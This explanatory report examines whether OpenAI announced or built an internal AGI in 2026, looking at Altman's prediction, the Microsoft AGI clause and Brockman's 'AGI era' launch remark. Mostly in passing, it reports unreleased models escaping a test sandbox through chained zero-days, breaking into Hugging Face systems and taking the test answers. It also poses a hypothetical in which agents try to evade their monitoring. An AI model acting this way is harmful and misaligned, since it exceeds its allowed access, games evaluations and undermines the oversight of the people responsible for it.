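# Did OpenAI announce an internal AGI by the end of 2026?

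## What exactly did Altman predict?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced large language models to the general public in late 2022. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It is now a business with tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue, and Altman is its chief executive. Its stated purpose is to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and to ensure that everyone benefits from it.

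AGI roughly means AI with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work, unlike a program that can only play chess. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and they disagree about whether a machine has to keep learning on the job, handle physical tasks or make discoveries to qualify.

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than much everyday talk about AGI. It excludes tools that need a person to steer them at every step and systems that only match human performance. High exam scores would not qualify a system either, because the definition concerns paid work.

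Even so, OpenAI did not specify in the Charter definition which humans the system has to beat (the average worker, or the best in each trade) or how to count "most" (by tasks, by hours or by wages). It is also unclear whether manual work counts. Depending on how one fills these gaps, a system that beats every accountant and programmer but cannot repair a boiler might or might not qualify as AGI.

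In an interview TIME published on 26 August 2026, Altman predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. As of 6 December, 25 days remain.

### The TIME article

The prediction appeared in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a long profile of the company by the journalist Alex Heath, based on extensive interviews with its leaders. In early August, Heath joined executives from some of OpenAI's main partners in MB0, a new building for research and computing, to watch a demonstration of an unreleased model called Astra. These details come from ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), a translation of the article's opening on a Russian state-media site. Altman had just returned from Washington, where he had privately briefed government officials on Astra. A week after the demonstration, he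 talked with Heath for more than two hours in MB0's library.

In one part of the demonstration, 16 AI agents (copies of a model that plan and act with little supervision) worked on a research-level mathematics problem. They split it into smaller problems, coordinated their work and assembled a proof from the pieces. In another, Astra very quickly created and edited documents in several ordinary desktop programs. Altman told the visitors that Astra would make possible "persistent agents", virtual colleagues that stay on a task for a long time. He expected its largest effect to come from people using it to produce new knowledge.

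Altman made the remark about AGI that other outlets picked up in this interview. He expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and he added: "That's a very AGI-like thing." eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), published the day after the interview, gives the English wording. Altman was speaking to business partners about a product that OpenAI was about to launch, and "AGI-like" can impress such an audience without committing the speaker to anything. The Russian translators turned it into a step towards AGI, which is a different claim, because a machine can resemble AGI in its ability to invent things and still fall short of it in several other respects.

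The year-end prediction went further because it had a date. Two of Altman's colleagues also told Heath how close they thought AGI was. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there. Greg Brockman, its president, talked about looking back in two years, which would be well after Altman's deadline.

Chen's figure is hard to reconcile with Altman's date if progress is assumed to be steady. OpenAI was a little under eleven years old in August 2026. If it had covered 80% of the distance in those 128 months, it had averaged about 0.6 percentage points a month. To cover the other 20% in the four months to the end of December, it would have to average 5 points a month, eight times as fast. This rough calculation doesn't refute Altman, because nobody thinks AI progress is that even, and the pace has plainly risen. But it shows how little we can learn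 from an estimate like Chen's, because we have no common unit for measuring the first 80% and the last 20%, and the last 20% could go quickly or take a decade.

Altman stood to gain from optimism that summer, whether or not it was warranted. He conceded to Heath that OpenAI had made missteps and had fallen behind where it wanted to be, both in its products and in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model). Its rival Anthropic had overtaken it. eWeek, citing TIME, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing by 2027. TIME disclosed ties to both companies. It has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, and its owner, Marc Benioff, is chief executive of Salesforce, which invests in Anthropic.

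### What the words commit him to

Altman predicted a system that *he* would call AGI, so the standard is his own opinion. In the same article, Heath gave readers the Charter definition, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman may well have had that definition in mind, but he did not commit to it, and he could apply a looser or stricter test in December without contradicting his prediction.

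Accounts of the interview differ on who would call the system AGI. In eWeek's paraphrase, Altman expected a system that "the company would call AGI"; in others, he was speaking for himself. The difference matters because a company calls something AGI by doing something that leaves a record, such as issuing a press release or publishing a post under its own name, whereas a person can hold an opinion for months without telling anyone. Outlets retelling an interview can easily turn a personal estimate into a company position. ИноСМИ's editors, for example, credited the 80% figure to OpenAI as a whole in their summary above the translation, although it was Chen's. The first-person reading fits an interview better and is the weaker claim, so it is fairer to hold Altman to it.

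"Would call" is even weaker than "will call". It describes how Altman would judge the system if somebody asked him, so his prediction could come true without him ever calling it AGI.

Altman would be judging an internal system, which is a model, or a set of agents, that runs inside the company and that the public cannot use. Astra was one when Heath saw it in early August, and stopped being one on 3 September, when OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. Companies usually have stronger systems in-house than on sale, partly because safety testing takes time and partly because they can use far more computing power on a single problem than a customer would pay for. Altman could therefore give an earlier date for an internal system than he could have for a product, but people outside the company would not be able to examine the system themselves.

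In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during a cybersecurity test. According to Altman, a model chained together several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) to reach the internet. It then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to the test. The public learned what OpenAI's unreleased models could do because the company reported this break-in. Without such an incident, outsiders depend on what OpenAI chooses to tell them.

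After the same episode, OpenAI froze or slowed some of its research and paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. That run was still on hold when eWeek reported on the interview at the end of August, about four months before Altman's deadline for AGI. He may have expected the pause to be short, or he may have thought that AGI would come out of work already well advanced. The second explanation would fit with the fact that he had just been showing Astra to visitors.

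The deadline, 31 December 2026, is the clearest part of the prediction. The system has to exist by then, but Altman can judge it to be AGI later. If he sincerely said in March 2027 that OpenAI had AGI in December 2026, the prediction would have come true on time, even though nobody outside the company could have known it then.

Altman did not promise to announce the system, release it, or let anyone else test it, and he might have good reasons for doing none of these. In July he suggested that if abilities like those in the Hugging Face incident kept arriving at that rate, developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, and he told Heath that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". A chief executive who took that seriously could keep a very capable system unreleased for a long time. OpenAI is not contractually required to declare AGI either.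 Brockman told reporters in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He was referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, as Siegler (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

### What Altman had been calling AGI

If the standard is Altman's opinion, his other statements in 2026 are the best evidence of what that standard requires, but they do not define a fixed test.

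Earlier in the year, Altman told Forbes for a profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." Both quotations are in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He added that literal AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he did not think it needed a big one.

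The retraction shows that Altman recognizes a literal sense of "AGI" and that OpenAI's systems of early 2026 did not satisfy it. He had plainly told a reporter that AGI was built or nearly built, then said within days that he had meant it spiritually. A statement from Altman that "we have AGI" therefore might not settle the August prediction, because he could reinterpret it in the same way.

On July 27, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported in Fortune that Altman believed the singularity had arrived. Fortune explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. The next day, the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy released an episode of his podcast *Invest Like the Best* in which Altman said AGI was very close and would not take much longer. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, provides an account and transcript in Chinese. If AI has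 already surpassed humans, it is hard to see how AI with merely human-level breadth can still be in the future. Altman is probably using "singularity" for a process that has begun and "AGI" for a point not yet reached, but he does not explain the distinction.

The podcast is the most informative of these sources because Altman said in it what was still missing. He found it hard to name things that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's current model, could not do, but he gave two. It could not learn continually, in real time, as an employee does in the first weeks of a job, and it could not carry out complex physical tasks on its own. He also acknowledged that people keep raising the standard for AGI, and said that the OpenAI of 2019 would certainly have called the models of 2026 AGI.

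In the same August podcast, Altman told Heath he expected robotics to have its ChatGPT moment, when ordinary people can type an instruction and watch a robot carry it out, in two to three years, meaning 2028 or 2029. If AGI must be able to do complex physical tasks, AGI by December 2026 would arrive well ahead of his own timetable for robots. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had a capable robot in its laboratory long before the public saw one. A simpler reading is that by August Altman had dropped the physical requirement, or had never meant it strictly, and had made invention the main criterion, since that was the ability he singled out as AGI-like when he showed off Astra.

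Altman's definition seems to follow whatever the newest model is good at, which makes "a system I would call AGI" a vague standard, and he decides what meets it. Changing the definition isn't necessarily dishonest, since people who work closely with a technology do change their minds about which abilities matter, and nobody has a better test. OpenAI makes the term vaguer still by using "personal AGI" for a business vision that includes chips, data centers, consumer devices and humanoid robots. In January 2025, Altman had already written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", according to a summary by Longterm Wiki.

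Altman also admitted on the podcast that he was perhaps too confident, at that moment, about OpenAI's progress and the models it was about to release. He spoke with Heath about two weeks after the episode came out.

### Three claims in one

People who ask whether Altman was right may be asking about any of three different claims. Much of the confusion since August comes from using evidence for one claim to judge another.

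- **Existence:** by 31 December 2026 OpenAI has an internal system that Altman would call AGI.
- **Announcement:** by the same date OpenAI says publicly that it has such a system.
- **Outside standard:** the system meets a definition of AGI that people outside OpenAI can check.

Altman predicted only the first. The question of whether OpenAI "announced an internal AGI" is about the second, and readers who care about jobs or safety mostly want to know about the third.

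A hypothetical case shows how much they can differ. Suppose that in mid-December a team at OpenAI connects several hundred copies of an unreleased model and gives them an open problem in materials science. After nine days the copies propose a new compound, and a laboratory confirms that it works. Altman reads the report, decides that a machine has invented something that matters, and tells two colleagues over dinner that this is AGI, meaning it literally. The existence claim would then be true, and so would his prediction.

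However, the safety team finds that the agents tried to get around their monitoring, so OpenAI does not release the system or mention it before the year ends. The announcement claim is therefore false. In January the company invites a few outside researchers to test the system on ordinary office jobs, using the Charter definition. It does brilliantly at programming and data analysis. But it cannot keep a small firm's accounts for a month without repeating mistakes that a clerk corrected in the first week, because it does not learn from the corrections, and it fails in the same way at most of the other jobs they try. The claim about an outside standard is also false, because the system does not outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman was still right, although nobody outside the company could have known it in December.

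Each claim needs different evidence. Readers can check for an announcement in what OpenAI publishes, and the main difficulty is deciding who speaks for the company. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, which is an executive's opinion, not a formal declaration by the company. Judging a system by an outside standard requires a written definition and access to the system, and outsiders have little access to an internal one.

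The existence claim is the hardest to settle because it depends on Altman's opinion of a system that few others have seen. A clear public statement from him before 31 December that OpenAI has such a system, meant literally, would largely confirm it. His silence would be weak evidence, since he never said he would make an announcement. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a statement from him around the turn of the year that OpenAI does not yet have such a system.

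## Does anything legal or financial depend on the word AGI?

A great deal depended on the word from 2019 to April 2026. Under OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest early investor, the two companies' rights would change once OpenAI reached AGI, so announcing AGI in those years would have been a legal step worth billions of dollars. Since April 2026, no known payment has depended on the term, and OpenAI's remaining reasons to use or avoid it are mostly commercial and political.

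### How the AGI clause worked

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power, but its leaders did not want to build products to earn it. They decided instead to license some of their "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them, according to the announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The deal did not cover AGI itself. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licensing income would fund OpenAI's efforts to build AGI.

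Microsoft could sell OpenAI's systems that fell short of AGI, but at a minimum it would have had no right to sell one that qualified as AGI. Willison describes a harsher version, in which reaching AGI would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Either outcome would have hurt Microsoft, which had built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models and invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2025.

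OpenAI's board alone had the power to declare AGI, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. The contract gave the board wide discretion. The 36-page agreement from 2019 became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes its definition, which matches the Charter's almost word for word and so has the same gaps. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

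A later agreement seems to have given Microsoft some protection. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, whose earnings it had capped. That maximum was about $100 billion. The wording Willison quotes is about the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn the money first. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* instead took the agreement to mean that OpenAI had to make the $100 billion, and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", since the company had never made a profit. Even if only the ability was required, a loss-making company would have found it hard to show that its system had it.

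### The unpublished paper on levels

In June 2025, while the clause was still in force, Wired reported that OpenAI had worked on a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" but had not published it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the Microsoft partnership had come up as a reason not to publish it, because the paper could have complicated a later declaration of AGI. OpenAI described the work as an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific research paper.

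A published scale could have made it harder for OpenAI's board to declare AGI. Suppose OpenAI had published a scale with five levels and placed its best model at the third. If the board had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked which level the new model had reached and who had checked. This makes the anonymous account plausible but doesn't confirm it, because companies also shelve papers that aren't very good.

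The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already shown employees a scale of this kind, with five levels: chatbots; "reasoners", which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; "innovators", which make new inventions; and systems that can do the work of an entire organization. The Decoder matched the Charter definition of AGI to the fifth level. By that reading, the ability to invent things, which Altman called "AGI-like" in August 2026, is one level below AGI.

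### From an expert panel to fixed dates

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now verify the declaration. The company did not name the panel's members or describe their test in its post. Microsoft also got rights to models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to OpenAI's best products.

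Some rights and payments still depended on AGI. In February 2026 the two companies stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been reached had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another revision, which replaced most of the conditions tied to AGI with dates.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
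| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI | Through any cloud provider; products normally ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

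OpenAI wrote that the revenue-share payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison wrote that, "as far as I can tell", this meant the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Brockman's September remark about the contractual trigger also suggests this.

A verified internal AGI could still end Microsoft's research rights if the October 2025 provision on them survived the April revision. Under that provision, the rights covered models meant only for internal use or research, which is the sort of system Altman predicted. Brockman's remark suggests that the provision did not survive, but OpenAI's April post does not settle the matter.

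Thurrott put Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which would come to about $8 billion a year at the roughly $40 billion in annual revenue that eWeek reported in August. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have ended those payments by declaring AGI and convincing the panel. Under the revised terms, it owes them through 2030, up to the cap, whatever it builds. Outsiders therefore have less reason to suspect that a claim of AGI is an attempt to escape its obligations to Microsoft. But they have also lost a safeguard, because no known payment now depends on a panel's approval, and OpenAI's executives can use the word without anyone checking.

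### Amazon's $35 billion

A second contract led to similar speculation. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. It had to pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones", according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Amazon blacked out the milestones in the public version. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, reported that reaching AGI might be one of them.

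Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. Taken literally, though, his statement covers deals that end at AGI, as Microsoft's rights once did, but not a payment that starts at AGI.

The question lost its practical importance in the summer. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon had paid the full amount by 31 July, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon gave no reason. The payment does not imply that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, because the contract let Amazon buy the shares early whenever it wanted. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had met neither condition and that Amazon agreed to pay in full after the April revision of the Microsoft contract allowed it to supply OpenAI with cloud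 services.

### Reasons to claim AGI

OpenAI's planned stock-market listing is the best-documented source of pressure to impress. The company filed confidential paperwork for the listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed similar plans (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*). Later that month, Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November, Brockman was still talking about a 2027 listing.

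It is reasonable to infer that calling a system AGI would help with this, since investors who pay a trillion-dollar price for a company with widening losses are mostly paying for what they think it will build. But none of these reports shows OpenAI's leaders planning to use the word for that purpose.

Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that in November Brockman described business customers as OpenAI's main source of revenue, in a market where it competes with Anthropic. It is much less clear whether those customers care about AGI. At the end of July OpenAI cut the prices of two models and made a third faster, to give businesses more for their money. A firm choosing software to process its invoices probably cares more about price and speed than about whether the software counts as AGI.

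Claiming AGI may also help a company recruit, since some researchers presumably want to work wherever AGI seems closest, but this is a weaker case because it is guesswork. OpenAI's mission gives it a more distinctive motive. Since 2019, its leaders have justified commercial deals as a way to pay for AGI, and a claim to have built it would let them argue that the deals had achieved their purpose. The claim would also lead people to ask why the company still needs so much money.

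Siegler argues that now that the Microsoft clause has ended and no contract depends on AGI, it has become a marketing term that OpenAI may as well use to its advantage, though he also thinks such claims will feed a growing backlash against AI.

### Reasons to avoid the claim

The public was visibly alarmed about AI in September 2026. An Anthropic employee warned on X that AI could destroy humanity and that the major laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, compared the reaction to February 2020, when the public began to take COVID seriously. She interviewed Altman on 11 September, eight days after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Altman told her that an OpenAI stock market listing would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen before 2027.

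Altman has tied the timing of the listing to concern about safety. He has not said the same about declaring AGI, but the same reasoning would apply. If OpenAI thinks the public is too worried for a share sale, it has reason to think the public is too worried to hear that it has built a machine that matches or outdoes human workers.

In the summer of 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this "a way for the company to steer clear of regulation" while OpenAI kept building more powerful models, according to a Fortune report relayed by the newsletter enlightenedspectator. Tegmark was guessing at a motive, and Altman had another reason to be careful with the word, because he was also renegotiating with Microsoft that summer. If he was avoiding it to keep regulators away, he had stopped by August 2026, when he attached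 a date to AGI.

Liability could matter more as the listing approaches, though this too is an inference. Companies that sell shares to the public can be sued for false statements in their listing documents. Formally declaring AGI in those documents would be risky, because investors who lost money could challenge the claim using any of many definitions. An executive's personal opinion is harder to prove false, so lawyers would probably prefer it to a statement in the company's name.

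The Charter also makes loose talk about AGI awkward, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Willison found in April 2026 that the text had not changed since at least March 2019.

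OpenAI would not trigger the Charter's promise by reaching AGI itself. But if it counts a model like Astra as AGI or nearly so, it becomes harder to deny that a rival with comparable models is also close. Anthropic presents itself as the kind of safety-conscious project the Charter describes. A stricter standard for AGI would delay the point at which the promise applies. No one has shown that this influences OpenAI's choice of words, and the company can decide for itself whether a rival qualifies.

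## Was "Welcome to the AGI era" an announcement?

On 3 September 2026, eight days after TIME published Altman's prediction, OpenAI released its new model as GPT-6 Astra. Brockman briefed reporters that morning and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Several outlets reported this as OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI. But earlier in the briefing, Brockman had said it was his own opinion that AGI had been reached, and he did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it.

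### What Brockman told reporters

The briefing was closed, so the public knows what was said through the journalists who attended. Their quotations overlap a good deal and rarely conflict, so the wording is fairly reliable.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported for Fortune that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. Brockman thought it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and also reasonable for people to call Astra the first AGI model.

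Brockman also guessed when people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI had been created. "I think it's going to be about this time," he said, and added that "it might be about this model". Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, printed the longest version of this remark. Axios printed only the last part, which on its own sounds more like a claim about Astra than a prediction of what other people would conclude. He had also talked to Heath in August about looking back in two years, so this seems to be how he usually approaches the question.

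Brockman's firmest words, "I think we're there," come from The Washington Post. Constantin (2026) relayed them for The Next Web in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. In the same remarks, Brockman said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified. Constantin took this to mean that Astra qualifies as AGI. Axios instead reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and was leaving users to decide about Astra. The Axios version is closer to the quotations, because "we're there" does not name a model.

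According to Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, whom Siegler quotes, Brockman had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which neither confirmed nor denied that OpenAI had achieved it. Altman had used similar language when he took back his claim to Forbes, calling it a "spiritual statement". The two men may not have meant the same thing by "spiritual", but the word let each keep his claim without having to defend it literally.

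Brockman had already used the phrase "the AGI era" before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which the analyst Ben Thompson recorded before the launch and published the day after it. "In some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now," he said. He was vaguer about which model had brought it about, suggesting that it was perhaps the previous one, perhaps Astra, or perhaps the next. Somewhere among them, he thought, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This is in the future tense and allows that Astra might fall short, so it is weaker than "I think we're there", which he said within a short time of the interview.

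Brockman said in the briefing that he connected AGI with Astra in particular because of computer use, meaning that the model looks at a screen and works a keyboard and mouse as a person does. He had been thinking about such a system since OpenAI began in 2015. According to Techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, he said during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit earlier in 2026 that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, and explained that its models were smart but "not fully connected to the world". Until Astra, programmers mostly had to write a separate connector for each piece of software they wanted a model to operate. Brockman told Thompson that computer use was almost a "universal connector". If he thought that connection to the world was most of what was missing, it makes sense that he saw Astra as the model that closed the gap.

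His colleague Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, seems to have disagreed. Chen gave Heath the same 80% figure in August, when Astra was already running inside the company. Either he thought computer use had not brought OpenAI much closer to AGI, or he was measuring something else.

### What OpenAI put in writing

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's long launch post for the model, mentions "AGI" only in the names of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are reasoning tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and "a new generation of intelligence". It came closest to Brockman's phrase by quoting Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress: "end of one era, start of another". OpenAI placed the quotation under the heading of scientific discovery, and Burnham did not call the new era the AGI era in it.

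OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not use the term either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document on the model's risks and safeguards, opens with nearly the same text and describes Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The qualifier "broadly deployed" leaves open whether OpenAI had a more capable system that it had not deployed broadly. That would be the kind of internal system Altman predicted, but the phrase is not evidence that one existed.

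The omission was probably deliberate. Thompson told Brockman that the launch post seemed very matter-of-fact compared with those of OpenAI's competitors, and asked whether OpenAI described AI as a tool out of conviction or for marketing reasons. Brockman answered that the team thinks hard about "how we want to present this kind of work to the world". He was discussing whether to describe a model as a tool or a person, not whether to call it AGI. Still, a team that considers its wording that carefully is unlikely to have left out "AGI", the company's central goal, by accident.

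Journalists differed on whether to attribute the AGI claim to OpenAI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote for Android Authority that OpenAI "isn't officially calling this AGI" and that one of its founders personally thought it was. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote for VentureBeat that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Franzen had received the launch materials in advance, but the phrase he quoted from them was "the world's best computer use model". His evidence for the AGI claim was Brockman's closing line.

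Headlines were less precise than the articles, and they differed on whether to attribute the claim to OpenAI. Axios used "OpenAI says" in its headline, but its story presents the belief as Brockman's own. The Guardian's headline, which AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* reproduces, also attributed the claim to the company, as did Ynetnews' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, says it may have reached human-level AI* and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra*. Gizmodo's writer, however, made fun of the hedging and summed up the pitch as "the precipice of the beginning of what could be the start" of AGI. Constantin's headline named Brockman, and Horne's mentioned "one of its founders".

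Because Brockman let readers judge, journalists also had to supply a definition of AGI, and his remark became a different claim in each of three outlets. Franzen quoted the Charter. Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, another of the company's definitions. Forlini described a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans. This covers more work than the Charter definition, which requires only most of it, but sets a lower bar for each job because matching humans would be enough.

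### Altman's "irrelevant marketing term"

Two days before the launch, Altman had dismissed the term AGI on the first episode of the Sources podcast, hosted by Alex Heath, who wrote the TIME profile. Information Age reports that he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Sources' *Trailer* gives the episode's release date as Tuesday, 1 September.

Altman said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and he thought many people would look at current models and conclude that it had arrived. When Heath asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, Altman said it would have no significance. He explained that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

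The Guardian contrasted this with Brockman's statement, but the two men disagreed more about using the term "AGI" than about the facts. Both thought the boundary was blurry and that reasonable people could place current models on either side of it. Altman concluded that the label was not worth arguing over, while Brockman used it to close a product launch. A company can consistently call a term marketing and use it that way, which is roughly what Siegler accused OpenAI of doing. Siegler also noticed that Altman, like Brockman, was already describing the launch as a moment people would look back on as the arrival of AGI.

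Altman's remark is harder to reconcile with his own prediction. The description of Sources' episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* covers many of the same topics as the TIME profile, including Astra, the Hugging Face break-in and the delayed training run. Since Heath conducted both interviews, they may well come from one conversation. If so, Altman used that conversation both to predict that he would have a system he would call AGI by December and to dismiss "AGI" as irrelevant. Even if the interviews were separate, he did both within a few weeks.

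Altman can consistently predict when AGI will arrive while seeing little point in declaring it. That view makes a formal declaration before 31 December less likely, but it doesn't change his prediction about the system itself. He had also played down the word before, including on the Big Technology Podcast, where he suggested that AGI might already have whooshed by, as Windows Central reported. He still attached a date to AGI in August, so his dismissals are only a rough guide to what he will say next.

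On launch day, Altman told Axios that the models after Astra would be "sobering for everybody". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* reports that four days later he said Astra gives every would-be founder "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". This is arguably a bigger claim than Brockman's, because genius-level ability in every field would exceed the human-level ability that most definitions of AGI require. But Altman probably did not mean it as a test result. He was encouraging people to start businesses, and his examples were modest. One was software that somebody had built with an earlier model and sold to 50 people.

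### The case for calling it an announcement

Brockman speaks for OpenAI with about as much authority as anyone. He co-founded the company, is its president, and was briefing reporters as part of an official launch. When he said "we're there", "we" meant OpenAI. He had already used "AGI era" in an interview recorded beforehand, so he knew what he was going to say and could easily guess which words would make the headlines.

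Brockman's answer to the question about a formal declaration can also support this reading. While the AGI clause was in force, declaring AGI was a distinct legal act with its own procedure. Once the contract no longer depended on AGI, no procedure or approval was required. One could argue that the difference between a formal and an informal declaration disappeared with the clause. In that case, an on-the-record statement by the president at a launch was as official as a declaration could be, and his remark about the contract meant that the reporter's question no longer applied.

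The hedges don't settle the matter either, because if an announcement had to be unhedged, a careful speaker could never announce AGI. AGI has no agreed test, so an honest person who believed OpenAI had built it would still say "I think" and admit that others might set the threshold elsewhere.

### The case against

OpenAI could have adopted the claim in writing, but it did not claim AGI in either the launch post or the safety overview it published that day. The end of the contractual procedure did not prevent it from doing so, since companies don't need a contract to announce things. OpenAI announced many other details about Astra that day, including its price per million tokens.

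A reporter also asked Brockman this exact question, and he answered with a remark about contracts and spirituality instead of saying yes. If he had wanted to make a formal declaration, he would probably have made it then.

His wording also suggests that this was not a company announcement. He said what he believed about where OpenAI stood and left readers to decide about Astra. In the Stratechery interview, he could not say whether the relevant model was the last one, this one or the next. If the president of a drug company told reporters that he personally thought a disease was cured, but the company's press release claimed only that the drug was its best yet, few people would say that the company had announced a cure.

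The case against is stronger, mainly because OpenAI's documents contain no such announcement and because of Brockman's answer to the direct question. The argument that the end of the AGI clause abolished formal declarations is too broad, because it would let any senior executive's opinion about AGI at an official event commit the company. Altman's "close, at least" two days earlier would then count as OpenAI's position too. The September statement was a public claim by a very senior executive but fell short of a formal declaration. OpenAI still got much of the publicity that a declaration would have brought, and it can truthfully deny having made one.

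### What the statement does for Altman's prediction

Even on the generous reading, the statement would not show that OpenAI had an internal system that *Altman* would call AGI, because Brockman was applying his own standard. Altman's standard was probably higher. He had been showing Astra to visitors in early August, and in the interview about a week later he still predicted AGI by the end of the year. He would have had no need to predict it if he already considered Astra AGI. This isn't conclusive, since "by the end of the year" can include the day he said it, but "sort of" and "close, at least" also suggest that he thought something was missing.

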